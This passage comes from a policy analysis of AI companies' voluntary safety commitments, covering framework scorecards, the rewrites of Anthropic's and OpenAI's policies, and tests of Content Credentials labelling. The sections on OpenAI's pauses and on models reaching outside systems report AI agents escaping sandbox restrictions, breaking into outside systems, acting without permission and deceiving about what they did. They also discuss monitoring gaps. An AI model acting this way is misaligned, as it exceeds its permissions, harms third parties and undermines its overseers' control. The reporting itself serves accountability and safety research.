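| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

These scores are very low, but the benchmark is deliberately demanding. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers call their own criteria aspirational. It may be fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies have already promised. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent.

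A company that copied the best practices would score 75 per cent on governance, against a median of 20 per cent. Banks and power stations have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them without inventing anything. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. On risk analysis, the best practices combined would score only 39 per cent. No company states what probability of severe harm it would consider unacceptable, or sets a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Part of the problem may be that nobody yet knows how to do risk analysis well.

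The researchers judged only the frameworks, so a company gets no credit for unpublished good practice, as with the White House scores. It could also score well while ignoring its own policy. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company gets credit for a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. Scoring also required some judgement, although they published their reasoning for all 780 scores. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, which came third. The paper discloses this, and suggests that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

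The study also describes the frameworks at only one point in time, and it scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Two companies changed their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some of their promises. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as AI research progressing at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 pace, but it replaced this figure with a reference to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function".

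Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They acknowledge that a company might simplify its public document while improving its internal practices. But the Seoul signatories had promised to publicly explain any change of approach and the reasons for it, so an unexplained revision falls short of the pledge even if the new policy is sensible.

The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts reached a similar ranking in July 2026. For safety frameworks, it gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks but received a D-, partly because they had dedicated safety teams. The small gap between them and xAI suggests that the panel gave little credit for simply publishing a framework.

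### The Chinese commitments and the New Delhi pledge

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as a substantial limitation. In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance launched its own AI Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies signed at first, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, as well as all three Chinese companies that eventually joined the Seoul pledge.

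AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the China AI Industry Alliance's commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul ones, and the two do overlap on red-teaming, security, openness about models' limits and safety research. But the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lacks the main Seoul promise. Companies agree to "define realistic safety risk baselines" and to disclose their safety measures, but not to publish those baselines or to withhold a model that crosses one.

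None of the three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The Future of Life Institute found none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba in July 2026. It cautions that Chinese companies must follow binding rules, such as those on security assessments before release, and that even draft standards influence them. So they may see less need for voluntary documents than American companies do. That could explain the missing frameworks, but it doesn't excuse the companies that promised to publish one.

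The next pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, did not address severe risks. The Indian government announced it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) described it as a pair of voluntary safety commitments. The first is to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI. India's technology minister said this would support policies on issues such as jobs, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. The second is to improve how companies test AI across languages and cultures. Better testing in Hindi or Tamil could expose real failures, but neither commitment contains a danger threshold or a promise to stop.

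Brookings (2026) saw the summit as a shift from AI safety towards spreading the technology and using it for development. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven companies that made the pledge. Four are Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). The other seven (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had all already signed at Seoul.

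## How Anthropic and OpenAI have applied and changed their own safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework were two of the earliest safety frameworks. Both companies have since built models that may have reached the danger levels they had described, and both have rewritten their policies. There is now a record of what each company did when its own rules became difficult to follow.

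### Anthropic's original rule and what it triggered

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, matched levels of capability to required sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

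The policy's best-known use came in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), when Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make a biological or chemical weapon. The safeguards included tighter security for the model's weights and automatic filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. That October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the RSP had so far come into force mainly to deal with people misusing models.

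Anthropic appears to have lost some business because of its filters. In a late 2026 reply to a critic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that competitors advertise looser ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the whole reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei has an obvious interest in describing his company's sacrifices, but outsiders can see for themselves the false alarms that annoy paying customers.

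In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifier filters that had gone unnoticed at the company for eleven months, and it raised its estimate of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The RSP had led Anthropic to add a safeguard after a worrying result, but that safeguard was incomplete.

### The 2026 rewrite

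Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP on 24 February 2026. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 called it "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems". The comparison is a little unfair because announcements are worded more loosely than policies, but the policy itself also moved away from the earlier commitment.

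Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry. It then sets out a Frontier Safety Roadmap for the company's own plans and a system of Risk Reports with outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The policy drops the earlier promise to stop even if competitors did not.

Anthropic said it wanted to keep the parts of the policy that had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Amodei later defended the change as necessary flexibility. He argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that careful development is possible, and that this works far better if it is at the frontier. On that view, pausing while others carry on would give up Anthropic's influence and gain little safety.

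A pause by one company may send its customers to a less careful one. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a commitment to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping is costly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He argued that because Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, everything depends on trust, and "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment".

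He also pointed to an awkward gap between Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic has not committed to meeting those recommendations alone, but if they describe what it would take to keep the industry safe, a company that does less is, by Anthropic's own account, not doing enough. Mowshowitz credited the company with keeping the ASL-3 safeguards, requiring senior executives and the board to approve large advances in capability, and promising a candid Risk Report every three to six months.

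The rewrite removed a definite condition for stopping, and outsiders mainly gained the Risk Reports, long published arguments that they could criticise. The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages and included some unflattering admissions. Mowshowitz lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including a case of unmonitored agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

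### OpenAI's thresholds and its clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has kept its if-then form, in which reaching the High or Critical level triggers safeguards. The current version, announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), applies these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

The same update moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other company policies. It also created a list of research categories for which OpenAI did not yet have mature tests, including models that undermine safeguards, copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests. Much of the trouble in 2026 came from models getting round restrictions, which is closer to the behaviour on this list than to any of the three areas with binding thresholds.

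The most disputed addition to OpenAI's policy in 2025 was a clause saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI judges most of these conditions itself. Public acknowledgement is the most useful of them because anyone can see whether it has happened. Like Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold, the clause has the weakness of tying safeguards to what rivals do, but it is narrower than Anthropic's rewrite because only a rival's actual release triggers it.

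### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra (first reported in Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules. The evaluations were preliminary, and OpenAI could have used that as an excuse to wait for clearer ones.

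Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a larger slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads remained paused until they met the new security standard. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models themselves.

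OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all runs, in training or elsewhere, in which models used tools. Under the new rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary would alert several teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they confirmed within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

On 20 September an agent in training got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported. If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI missed its month-old standard by about two hours.

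OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, was based on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. When this proved false, the company abandoned the model and paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until 1 October.

Around the end of the pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to proceed without permission. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the decision but also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described it as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. GPT-6 Astra, the subject of the August warning, was already on sale.

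OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, turned these reactions into standing rules. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central control can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment by trying to break out. OpenAI also requires safety cases, though in September it had called them an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This account is OpenAI's own, and METR separately found gaps in the company's internal monitoring.

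### Models that reached outside systems

The restraint followed a series of failures. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed this the same month, and on 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents.

Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a fourth, which had happened in January. The company discovered it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and published it on 9 September, some eight months after the event, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for looking, though it found the fourth case only because it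 was preparing files for an outside body.

All four incidents happened in security tests from the same supplier. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were best understood as the result of this mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later withdrew from that position, and Amodei has since conceded that the company could have handled the letter better.

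The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). The configuration mistake cannot explain this behaviour, because the institute had switched on internet access deliberately. The model was running without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general releases, so the figure does not show how often customers would see such behaviour. The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic published its own detailed assessment on 23 October.

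Companies may announce only a small share of their incidents. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face break-in was just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI then named four outside evaluators that would get deep access to its models and systems, and linked the step to its promises in the White House Accord of September 2026.

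Companies also choose which models get a safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's public safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and called the industry's current path unacceptable. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson argued that specific rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic in September, warning that neither company was acting responsibly. Resignations do not prove that anyone broke a particular rule, and most staff stayed, but both of these employees had seen from inside how their companies worked.

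### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR's reviews are the closest thing to an outside check on how Anthropic applies the RSP. An early one came out alongside the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues in October 2025. METR's later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. Anthropic had based its judgement that its model was below the relevant threshold mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

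In October METR reviewed a different part of the August report, which covers the risk that a model with the wrong goals would cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

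They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

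Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes several claims that support one another: that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. Capability mattered so much partly because a model's goals and the quality of monitoring matter less if the model cannot carry out a catastrophe in secret. If the tests for hidden misalignment or the monitoring are in doubt, the argument depends mostly on the capability claim.

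Risk can rise as models become more capable, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe covertly, a 10 per cent chance that it has goals that would lead it to try, and a 50 per cent chance that safeguards would fail. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.25 per cent. If a later model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe covertly and nothing else improves, the risk is 5 per cent, twenty times as high. Agreement that the risk was low in July 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the next model's risk will be low.

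METR had much better access for its next review, which covered automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the RSP's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research since the previous Risk Report.

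Anthropic redacted much of the evidence this time. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) says he promised a further report on where Anthropic stood against the RSP. Readers therefore know that an independent group disputes whether Anthropic has passed a threshold, but they cannot settle the dispute from the published evidence.

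### Did the policies cause the restraint?

The companies took several costly steps, and their written policies required only some of them.

| Step | What prompted it | Did the written policy require it? |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Possible help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes |
| No general release of Mythos-class models until June 2026 | Skill at finding software flaws | Apparently not |
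| Slower development of Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber capability | Yes |
| Two-week training pause, reported in August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and the Astra results | In part |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026 | An agent in training reached the internet | No threshold did, but a safety case had failed |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | Deception and acting without permission | No threshold covered this |

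The slower development of Astra is the strongest evidence that a self-written rule can influence a company's decisions. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, set a Critical level for cyberattacks and limits on further development at that level, and OpenAI acted while the evidence was still uncertain. But the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier, and a company in that position might have slowed a powerful hacking model even without a framework.

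Anthropic's handling of its Mythos-class models makes that alternative more believable. The company had such models in February 2026 but at first gave them only to selected partners, who used them to find and fix flaws in important software. Amodei estimated that the delay used up a significant part of a several-month lead. Yet cyberattacks were not among the four threats in the August Risk Report, which covered misalignment, automated research, and known and novel chemical or biological weapons. Managers held back a valuable product because they thought releasing it would be dangerous, although no threshold required it.

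This lowers the estimate of how much the policies added, though probably not to zero. Both frameworks require testing, and managers can't respond to test results unless someone runs the tests. Staff who want to slow down can also cite the framework. Nobody has compared companies with and without such policies closely enough to measure either effect.

### A rule its author can rewrite

Anthropic revised the RSP four more times between February and July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It made these revisions about once every five weeks, whereas more than a year had passed between the first version and the second. Frequent revision is not necessarily bad, because models had outgrown many of the tests behind the older thresholds, and a law with outdated thresholds could have stayed in force for years. In August 2026, OpenAI also decided to rewrite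 its framework as its models approached or crossed the existing limits. The changes it announced made its safeguards stricter.

A company that can revise its own rules can withdraw a promise instead of keeping or breaking it, so the promise lasts only while keeping it costs less than publicly abandoning it. Take the earlier example of a company that has promised outside tests costing $20 million. An independent checker has raised the expected loss from a secret breach to $30 million, so keeping the promise is now cheaper than breaking it. But if the company can openly withdraw the promise, and the bad press would cost $15 million, withdrawal is the cheapest choice and the checker has no breach to find.

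A company cannot withdraw a duty set by law the way it can withdraw its own safety policy. It can lobby to change the law, but that takes time and requires others to agree. California's frontier AI law falls between company policies and duties set by law, because it binds companies to frameworks they write themselves. It also requires them to report some incidents to the state.

Both companies have responded to such laws by writing a second document. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that exceed legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate to whom Amodei was replying, complained that it was weaker than the RSP and contained nothing binding about the use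 of models inside the company. Amodei defended this, too, as necessary flexibility. With two documents, a company can give regulators only what the law demands and keep its more ambitious promises in the document it can change without a legislature's consent.

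## Content Credentials: a labelling standard run by a non-profit

Many of the largest AI developers and platforms have backed Content Credentials, a technical standard for labelling AI-generated pictures. Outsiders can rarely test whether an AI company follows its own safety policy, but they can much more easily test whether a social media site labels AI-generated pictures, because anyone can upload one and look. Journalists have checked what the platforms do with the standard.

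### Who runs the standard

The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, and it released the first full version of the standard in January 2022.

C2PA is legally a project of the Joint Development Foundation, which gives groups of companies a ready-made structure for writing standards together (C2PA, 2025). Companies join by signing the foundation's *Membership Agreement*, and a steering committee runs the project under a charter. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined that committee in 2024, and TikTok followed in July 2026. The committee therefore includes many of the companies that would have to implement the standard. They know what is technically feasible, but they have little reason to punish one another for ignoring it.

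### How a credential works

1. An AI system or a camera makes a file and attaches a record of what made it. On a clip from Sora, OpenAI's video app, the record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".
2. The software signs the record. It computes a short digital fingerprint of the picture, then uses a secret key to lock the fingerprint and the record together.
3. Editing software that supports the standard adds an entry for each change and signs again.
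4. A viewer's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. If someone has altered the picture or the record without adding a valid entry, the check fails.

A valid signature shows who vouches for the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene is real. Root.cz's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, a Czech explainer, points out that a missing credential does not prove that a picture is fake either.

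The record is metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture. It can be deleted but not changed, so the word "tamperproof", often used in news reports, is only partly accurate. A platform that makes its own copy of an upload can leave the metadata out, and viewers then see the same picture with no record to check.

A watermark hides a signal in the pixels or the sound itself, so it can survive when the metadata is gone. But it usually carries much less information than metadata, and a viewer needs the right detector to find it, so the two methods work best together. The state senator behind California's latest labelling law warned that some marking methods cannot yet withstand file compression, added noise or deliberate forgery, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

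### Who has adopted it

By February 2026, C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with working applications of Content Credentials. That is a large number for a voluntary standard, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users see a label.

AI developers have gone furthest. OpenAI and Google attach signed credentials to the images they generate. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026) reports that Google had also put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, when it announced that OpenAI, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia would use it too. This fits the record of the 2023 White House pledge, where watermarking was the best-kept promise.

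The camera makers Sony and Nikon are members. Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone to support credentials in its own camera app. Apple has begun to engage with the effort, according to PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026).

TikTok and LinkedIn said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video. Meta said that year that it would do the same for images, and Pinterest followed in April 2025. Twitter joined the coalition in 2021 but left after Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X.

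### What happened when journalists uploaded AI files

| Test | Date | What the testers uploaded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | October 2025 | One Sora video, to eight platforms | One platform disclosed that it was synthetic; none kept the credential |
| Indicator, first audit | October 2025 | 516 posts, across five platforms | 169 correct labels (33%) |
| Indicator, second audit | March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, across five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |

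For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters confirmed that their clip carried a credential, then posted it with each platform's default settings. All eight platforms stripped the credential. Only YouTube added a disclosure, which read "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI, and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open. One clip cannot give a reliable failure rate, but the same result on eight platforms is unlikely to be chance.

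Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test over three weeks that autumn. It posted AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 per cent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label files from their own AI tools, while TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

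In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

### Why joining did not lead to labels

Much of the failure came from companies using incompatible metadata. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, traced which platforms read which marks. OpenAI and Google used different versions of C2PA metadata. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its AI tools used an older photo tag that IPTC maintains. LinkedIn read C2PA metadata but not the older tag. Pinterest read both but could not handle Google's more complex version of C2PA.

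The two best platforms, LinkedIn and Pinterest, probably tied at 67 per cent because each could read two of the three companies' formats. LinkedIn recognised all the files from OpenAI and Google but none from Meta, while Pinterest recognised OpenAI's and Meta's files but not Google's. If each company's tools supplied about a third of the files, reading two formats would produce that score.

Incompatibility is a real but solvable technical problem. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every OpenAI file in the March test. IPTC recommends that AI developers attach both kinds of mark, which would help immediately. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, argued that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA now and lack only the will. IPTC has an interest in promoting its own tag, but the OpenAI results support his argument.

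Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally and never show them to users. Even when a platform does label content, the label may be hard to find. The Verge noticed that Instagram's "AI info" label could appear in the phone app but not on the website.

There are some good reasons for caution. Phones routinely combine several shots and use AI to remove noise, so a platform that labels every trace of AI will annoy people who have photographed a real concert. Inconsistent labelling can also mislead, because users who get used to seeing labels may take an unlabelled fake for a real picture. That risk is a better argument for labelling consistently than for leaving the system unfinished.

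TikTok reports that it has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using credentials, watermarks and creators' own disclosures (C2PA, 2026). It is unclear what share of the platform's AI-generated items this represents, because the total isn't given. If TikTok carried 9 billion, it would have missed two-thirds of them, roughly its failure rate in the March test.

The tests also used files from well-known companies that had promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark, so a perfect score would still leave out some of the most harmful fakes. In October 2025, even OpenAI's version of Sora for software developers added neither a credential nor a visible watermark.

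The earlier condition for when a company benefits from keeping a promise depends on the chance of discovery and the consequences of breaking it. Here discovery was likely, because anyone can test a platform by uploading a file. But there was no legal penalty, and the bad publicity in October was apparently not enough to make Instagram do better by March. The other four platforms did improve, but the audit is only one possible reason, because new laws were due that summer.

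### The 2024 elections accord relied on what companies reported

Outsiders learn much less when they cannot run a test, as with the pledge that technology companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) reported that the companies promised to take "reasonable precautions" against AI fakes that could disrupt elections. Twenty companies signed at first, and the number later reached 27. Their eight commitments included developing watermarks and metadata, detecting and labelling deceptive election content, and being open with the public about their efforts.

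After three months, policymakers and researchers told CyberScoop that they had not seen enough concrete action. The fullest review came a year after the signing, in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. It looked at three chances the signatories had to report their progress. While 85 per cent replied to a letter from Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across all three, companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments on average.

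Google's reply described specific projects and a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, while X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert". The accord set no common measures and gave nobody a right to audit, so the reviewers relied on what companies told them. As with the White House scores, a good rating may show only that a company reported well. TikTok was one of six companies that responded on all three occasions, yet in Indicator's first audit it labelled no AI videos from outside its own app. The comparison is imperfect because the accord covered only deceptive election content, while Indicator tested AI content in general.

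The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI fakes had changed the result of a major election in 2024. This doesn't show that the accord worked, because nobody knows how many fakes there would have been without it. The center wanted signatories to pay into a common fund for independent audits, so that nobody would have to rely on the signatories' own claims.

### What the law adds in Europe and California

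Since August 2026, laws in both the European Union and California have required companies to mark AI-generated content. The two laws apply to different companies.

| | Content Credentials alone | Article 50 of the EU AI Act | California's AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must AI developers mark their output? | No | Yes, including text | Yes for images, video and audio, where technically feasible |
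| Must platforms keep and show the marks? | No | No, only "strongly encouraged" to keep them | From 1 January 2027, for large platforms |
| Must cameras offer marks? | No | No | From 2028, for new devices |
| Penalty | No legal penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, or $50,000 for falsely claiming that a system is mainly an aid for disabled people, with each day counting separately |

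The European duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Businesses that publish deepfakes must also label them visibly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude platforms that only pass on other people's content and individuals who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons. If a private person posts such a deepfake on Instagram, the maker of the AI tool must have marked the file, but Article 50 does not require the poster or Instagram to disclose that it is a deepfake. Other laws may still apply, but the AI Act does not close the gap found in the upload tests.

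Developers can meet the duty by following a voluntary code of practice. It calls for signed metadata, a hidden watermark and a free public way to detect them. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, so that nobody has to try each company's tool in turn. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC interprets it to mean that no other technology meets the requirements for signed metadata, as published in CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

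On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the EU AI Act's transparency code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta's European policy chief supported the code but warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). Companies that don't sign must show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

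California's law goes further than the voluntary system on its weakest point, how platforms handle provenance data. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than 2 million monthly users must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and show users a clear notice, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 853*. They must also not knowingly strip the data if keeping it is technically feasible.

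The state amended the act through SB 1000, which took effect when the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The text (CalMatters, 2026) extends the duty to every publicly accessible generative AI system, whereas the earlier version covered only those with more than a million monthly users. The hidden mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" and work with widely recognised industry standards. Platforms only have to read marks that follow such standards. SB 1000 also dropped the duty to offer users a visible label, partly out of concern that people would assume anything unlabelled was authentic.

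The penalties differ widely. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a European fine of up to €3 billion. In California, a single ordinary violation lasting a year would cost 365 × $5,000, or about $1.8 million, although a court could impose much more if it counted each unmarked file as a separate violation.

Enforcement has formally begun in both the EU and California. In the EU it began on 2 August, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and national authorities share the job with the EU's AI Office. In California, the attorney general and local government lawyers can sue companies that fail to mark their output, TechInformed reported. There is no sign yet of a fine or lawsuit under either set of rules, and the European grace period for older systems ended only this week.

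The Californian platform duty will be the easiest part to evaluate. Indicator's two audits provide a baseline from before the law, whereas the White House pledge never had a baseline. If platforms show the new notices only to Californians, testers could also upload a file and compare what people inside and outside the state see.

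## Public scorecards of AI companies by non-profits and universities

Universities and non-profits can grade AI companies in public, but they cannot force them to do anything. Indicator's upload tests were a simple form of public grading. Scorecards cover many more practices, most of which outsiders cannot test, so graders rely heavily on what companies publish or tell them.

The Future of Life Institute says its aim is "creating reputational pressure" to offset competition that may reward profit over safety. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how such pressure might work. Journalists, customers, investors and lawmakers can use the scores to press a company for changes. The criteria give the company specific targets, and staff who already wanted more openness can point to them. A scorecard makes outsiders more likely to notice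 when a company fails to keep a promise, but this does the company little harm unless people it depends on, such as customers, care about the result.

### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

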